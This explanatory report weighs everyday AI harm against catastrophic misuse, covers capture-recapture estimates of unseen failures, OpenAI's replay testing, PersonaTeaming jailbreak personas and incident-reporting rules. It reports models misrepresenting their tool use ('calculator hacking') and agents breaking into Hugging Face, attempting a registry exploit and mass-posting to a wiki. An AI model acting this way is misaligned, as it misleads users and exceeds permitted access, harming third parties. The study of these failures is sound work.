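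OpenAI's cases involve more familiar crimes. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the company banned a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance scams, fake investments and bogus police calls. Nobody knows the total losses, though some of the scammers mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, according to the Chinese news report *ChatGPT成诈骗工具，OpenAI重拳出击* (凤凰网, 2026).

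Propaganda has often done less than its makers hoped. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an elaborate operation that seems to have reached few people. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre in Latin America. Much of its published material came from local employees who apparently didn't know that Russians ran the centre.

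That example, like the lawsuits, raises the question of how much of the harm would have happened without AI. Anthropic calls the harm that AI adds *uplift*. Scammers and propagandists were active long before chatbots, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that they mostly fitted AI into their existing methods. The uplift for hacking is probably growing. Anthropic describes individuals who attacked dozens of organisations in ways that would once have needed a skilled team. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers are moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous agents.

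### A frequent harm against a rare catastrophe

None of these reports gives the chance of a catastrophe, so any comparison with everyday harm has to assume one. The assumptions below are invented, and use years of healthy life as a common unit:

| | Everyday harm | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 36.5 billion chats a year | One year |
| Chance | 1 in 1 million chats | 1 in 10,000 years |
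| Harm each time | 0.1 healthy years, or about five weeks | 40 million healthy years (1 million deaths at 40 years each) |
| Expected loss per year | 3,650 healthy years | 4,000 healthy years |

The chance of catastrophe here means the chance that AI adds. On these numbers, the two harms are almost equal. If that chance is instead 1 in 1,000, catastrophic misuse is about 11 times as bad as everyday harm, and if it is 1 in 1 million, everyday harm is about 90 times as bad.

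The everyday rate could also be wrong by a factor of ten or more, but researchers can narrow it down by sampling more chats and following up more users. They can't do the same for the catastrophe. If the yearly chance were constant, four years without one would rule out only chances above 53% a year, at 95% confidence. The number of deaths is almost as uncertain. If it were 10,000 instead of 1 million, the expected loss would fall from 4,000 healthy years to 40.

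The jailbreak tax may matter even compared with these uncertainties, because a weapons project has many steps. If usefulness is proportional to test scores, a model that keeps 92.3% of its capability is only 1.4 times as useful as one that keeps 66.9%. But if ten steps all had to go right, and those percentages were the chance of success at each, the first model would succeed 45% of the time and the second 1.8%, a 25-fold difference. In practice, people can check and repeat a failed step, so the true difference is probably smaller.

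### Which to put first

People who put catastrophic misuse first argue that society can't learn from it by trial and error. A developer can correct bad medical advice after the first complaints, but the first successful biological attack might kill a million people. Waiting for clear evidence is also risky because models keep improving. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully help an expert with dangerous biology, but that it could no longer give this assurance for its current models.

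Critics can reply that this argument works for almost any disaster if someone assumes a large enough death toll. Proposed safeguards such as biology filters also get in the way of useful research, and the virologists' platform sent its blocked requests elsewhere. One company's filter therefore reduces misuse of that company's model more than it reduces the risk to the world.

The case for putting present harms first is that the victims already exist, and many of them are young or ill. The product hurts them without a criminal's involvement, so the developer is more directly responsible. The developer can also check whether a change works by looking at the next month's conversations, whereas it may never know whether a filter prevented a catastrophe.

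However, people harmed today can make themselves heard. Families sue, journalists investigate, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days of users' complaints. Future victims of an attack can't complain beforehand, so a developer that responded only to complaints would do nothing about weapons until after an attack.

Both arguments are about which problem is bigger, but a developer choosing its next project needs to know how much harm that project would prevent. Using the table's numbers, a first set of filters that cut the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would save 3,600 healthy years annually. A second set that cut the chance tenfold again would save only 360, while halving everyday harm would save 1,825. If each project costs about the same, the developer should build the first set of filters, then work on everyday harm, then build the second set. If the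 chance started at 1 in 1,000, the second set would save 3,600 years and should come before the work on everyday harm.

For now, the companies either choose these numbers or act as if they had chosen them. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted by WDBO, objects that they are making "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

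## Combining the sources to estimate what none of them has seen

Any estimate of total harm has to allow for failures that nobody has recorded. Each source of evidence misses some of them:

| Source | What gets in | Denominator | Largest blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | Harms that somebody has described in public | None | Harms whose victims don't know that AI played a part |
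| Conversation logs | Chats that a company or research project has kept | Conversations, messages or users | Whatever happens after the chat |
| User studies | What volunteers do and say over minutes or weeks | Participants | Rare disasters |
| Complaints and user audits | Failures that annoy or alarm people | Rarely known | Harms that users welcome or don't notice |
| Red teaming | Failures that testers try to provoke | Attack attempts | Harms that nobody told the testers to look for |
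| Developers' reports on agents | Cases that the company found and chose to publish | Unpublished | Cases that it missed or kept private |

These six sources tend to miss the same failures. When victims can't recognise a harm, it is missing from incident reports, complaints and questionnaires. Treating the misses as unrelated would therefore underestimate how many failures escape all six. If each source had an even chance of catching a failure, for example, that assumption would put the share at less than 2%.

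Harm to bystanders is easy to miss in this way. One agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list, and a red team would have had no forbidden request to test in that case.

Small errors with late consequences can also go undetected. Suppose a city's housing chatbot tells tenants, in Vietnamese, that they have 30 days to contest an eviction when they have 10. The city keeps the logs, the answer looks helpful, and a tenant who misses the deadline may blame herself. The sources also contain little information about slow changes, such as students learning less because they rely on AI, or about models people run on their own computers.

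### Estimating the unseen from the overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back. If a fifth of a later catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish. *Capture-recapture* applies this reasoning to any two lists:

estimated total = (length of first list × length of second list) ÷ number of items on both lists

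Suppose users find 60 types of failure in a chatbot, red teamers find 50, and 10 types are on both lists. The users found a fifth of the red teamers' failures, so their 60 are probably about a fifth of the total. The estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 10, or 300. Together the two lists contain 100 different types, which leaves an estimated 200 unseen.

This calculation assumes that the red teamers are equally likely to find a failure whether or not users have found it. Even if that is true, chance has a large effect on the estimate. If there were actually 300 failures, lists of this length would usually overlap by between 5 and 15, so the estimate could be anywhere from 200 to 600.

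The assumption fails if the two groups look in different places. Suppose there are really only 200 types of failure. Half of them mostly occur in everyday use, and half mostly occur under attack:

| | Everyday failures | Failures under attack | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Found by users | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Found by red teamers | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Expected on both lists | 2.75 | 2.25 | 5 |

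The lists are as long as before, but the expected overlap is only 5, so the estimate is 600, three times the true number. Researchers could avoid this by estimating each column separately, but such small overlaps would make the results very unstable. For everyday failures, for example, an overlap of one gives an estimate of 275, and an overlap of three gives 92.

Publicity has the opposite effect. Suppose there are 300 failures, but press coverage leads both groups to the same ones, so 20 appear on both lists instead of 10. The estimate falls to 150. Users and red teamers may well look in different places and also follow the same press coverage, and two lists alone aren't enough to tell which error is larger.

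The estimate leaves out failures that neither group could have found. If the chatbot had another 1,000 failures that took years to cause noticeable harm, the lists would not change and the estimate would still be 300. The result is therefore best treated as an estimate of what more searching of the same kind would find.

The estimate also depends on which failures are counted as the same. If "wrong dose of a painkiller" and "wrong dose of an antibiotic" become one type, the lists get shorter and a larger share of their items match. With lists of 30 and 25 broader types and an overlap of 15, the estimate would be 50. Developers also keep changing their models. If a company fixes what users report before the red team starts work, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

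A search of the research site arXiv found no actual use of capture-recapture on AI flaws, though somebody may have published one elsewhere. Developers are best placed to try it, because they have both users' reports and red-team findings for the same version of a model.

### Replaying real conversations on a new model

Other methods combine the two approaches directly. They look for failures before release, as a red team does, but use material from ordinary use. In OpenAI's replay method, the best tested of these, a new model rewrites the last reply in real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. An automatic grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used.

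OpenAI compared the replays with its Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It used both methods to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common after release. Where the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predictions were correct 92% of the time and the Challenging Prompts predictions 54%, little better than chance. Across all kinds of misbehaviour with a change that large, the replay predictions were correct 84% of the time.

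The replays did less well against a simple forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. They were more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the replays were more accurate for 8 of those. Replaying is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but a developer can't know beforehand whether it will.

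The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum but behaves as if it had searched for information. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At 100 million replies a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of the predicted 1,700. OpenAI attributes most of its large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product, which it may be able to reduce.

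OpenAI also checked whether replays could have revealed calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated search of the replayed conversations would have found it before release, even though nobody had listed it as something to look for. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the failure was fairly common.

Replays can still miss rare failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Extrapolating from a model's riskiest requests might help with such cases. Replays also lack most of what is missing from the logs they come from. OpenAI left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

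Outsiders can replay WildChat's public conversations instead. Doing so correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. The resulting estimates of how often each kind of misbehaviour would occur were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat estimates are accurate enough to identify the more common problems, but probably not to compare two similar products.

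Agents are harder to replay because they change things outside the conversation. Letting an unreleased agent work on live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore used a second model to simulate the replies of the agent's tools, and tested this on its own staff's coding sessions. When the simulator had access to the original session, the code and records of past replies, a model comparing the results could hardly tell the simulated sessions from the real ones. It mistook the simulation for the real session 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator had no such access.

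### Testing with old failures and invented users

The Challenging Prompts are an example of turning past failures into tests. They are a poor way to predict changes because OpenAI chose prompts that earlier models had failed on. A new model may handle those prompts better and do worse on others.

Old failures are more useful for checking whether a known problem has gone away. In Wang and colleagues' simulation of the Replit incident, current models often repeated the old mistake, and a developer doesn't need a forecast to know this needs fixing. Developers can also use an incident to write tests for similar situations. Based on the bromide case, for example, they could ask a model what might replace other substances in the diet, with and without mentioning food.

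Red teams can also imagine who might be typing. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added such *personas*, some expert attackers and others ordinary users, to a program that rewrites harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards. The program started from up to 150 harmful requests and attacked six models. The table gives averages across the models. In the last column, a higher score means that the prompts had fewer words in common.

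| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety of wording (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts generated to suit each request | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Users generated to suit each request | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas made attacks more successful. Ordinary-user personas had little effect on success but made the wording more varied in two of the three cases.

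These results don't show that ordinary users are less likely to encounter a failure. Every prompt began as a request for something harmful, so even the yoga instructor persona was asking for forbidden help. More varied wording also doesn't necessarily lead to more varied harms. A test of everyday use would have to give the personas everyday aims, as in the study where simulated people confided in Replika. Deng and colleagues also attacked models that are now old, such as GPT-4o.

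Deng and colleagues then let 11 professional AI testers write their own personas. Ten of them based at least one on themselves, usually with details such as hobbies and where they grew up. They said they wouldn't have thought of some of the prompts the program wrote from these descriptions. But people who wrote in the first person were more reluctant to push towards harmful content, and one said that writing "I" felt too close. Personas based on real testers may therefore add new ideas while avoiding the worst subjects. Generated personas can be stereotyped, a problem NIST reduced by recruiting real people for its field tests.

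### Where people can report a failure

A person who finds a failure still has to report it to someone who can fix it. In 2025, Longpre and colleagues described AI flaw reporting as neither streamlined nor compatible between organisations. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting channels run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each have a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could lead to an incident. OpenAI has a separate form for safety incidents, and Google sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere. A person who gets dangerous advice after asking a plain question may not think of it as a vulnerability or know that another form exists. Even the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted were often unaware of the developers' channels.

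The forms have between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 channels accept anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although one flaw can affect several companies' models. A tester who wants to warn every affected company has to fill in a form for each.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting any *flaw*, which they define as conditions or behaviour that allow a breach of a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The form has only six required fields, and people can send a report to many developers, agencies and databases at once. The designers consulted 49 experts, but they haven't yet measured whether the form leads people to report more flaws.

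A shared format would also help with capture-recapture, because researchers could match failures between lists more easily. But if one tester sends the same report to six organisations, their lists will overlap even if their own searches have nothing in common. The estimate of unseen failures will then be too low unless each list records who first found each failure.

Outside testers also take legal risks. In its reply to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that evading its safeguards broke the terms of use, and a tester who did the same might lose their account or face a legal claim. If a model produces child sexual abuse material, even keeping the evidence can be a crime, and few of the 12 channels explain what to do in that case. FLARE-AI directs people to the authorities instead of accepting the report. Longpre and colleagues call for *safe harbour* protections, which shield good-faith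 researchers from legal action, but they acknowledge that a better reporting form doesn't settle who is liable.

### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), companies that signed the EU's code of practice also have to consider near misses when they assess risks, but they don't have to report them. The code includes a statement that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which is meant to encourage reporting.

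Cases involving OpenAI's agents show how much depends on the threshold. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company notified the AI Office of the break-in at Hugging Face, but not of an incident at RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers made the RubyGems incident public and said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it couldn't confirm this.

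The third case is the German wiki, where the agents wrote about 18,000 posts. The code sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki doesn't clearly involve either (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*).

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesperson saying that the Commission had an incident report from OpenAI, and Hennis takes that report to be about the wiki. Euractiv wrote 11 days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki. The spokesperson may have meant the report on Hugging Face. If so, OpenAI seems to be reading its duty to report narrowly, as Euractiv suggests.

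Even break-ins may not always have to be reported under the EU AI Act. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face case was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The AI Office is reportedly investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, but lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

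The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as tools that screen job applicants. The EU has postponed its main deadline for standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*), so reports about them may be slow to arrive.

California's law SB 53 is meant to give policymakers more evidence about the risks of the most advanced models. Yet Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet the law's threshold for a report. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but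 Verify* that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The voluntary and compulsory channels admit different findings:

| Channel | What it admits | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' vulnerability programmes | Weaknesses in the company's own products | Most bad answers to ordinary questions |
| OpenAI's content form | Safety incidents in its own products | Other companies' products |
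| AI Incident Database | Documented harms and near misses from any system | Private events |
| FLARE-AI | Almost any flaw in any system | Failures that nobody noticed |
| EU duty for powerful models | Serious incidents | Near misses and minor harm |
| California's SB 53 | Incidents above the state's threshold | The Hugging Face break-in |

The bromide poisoning would be hard to report through most of these channels. It involved no vulnerability in the usual sense, and although it seriously harmed someone's health, a developer can only report cases it knows about.

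A wrong painkiller dose that gives 10,000 people a day an upset stomach could stay below the EU's reporting threshold indefinitely, because no single case would be serious. A duty to publish failure rates would cover such harms better than a duty to report incidents. Developers could already produce some of these rates, since OpenAI checks its replays against the rates it measures after release.
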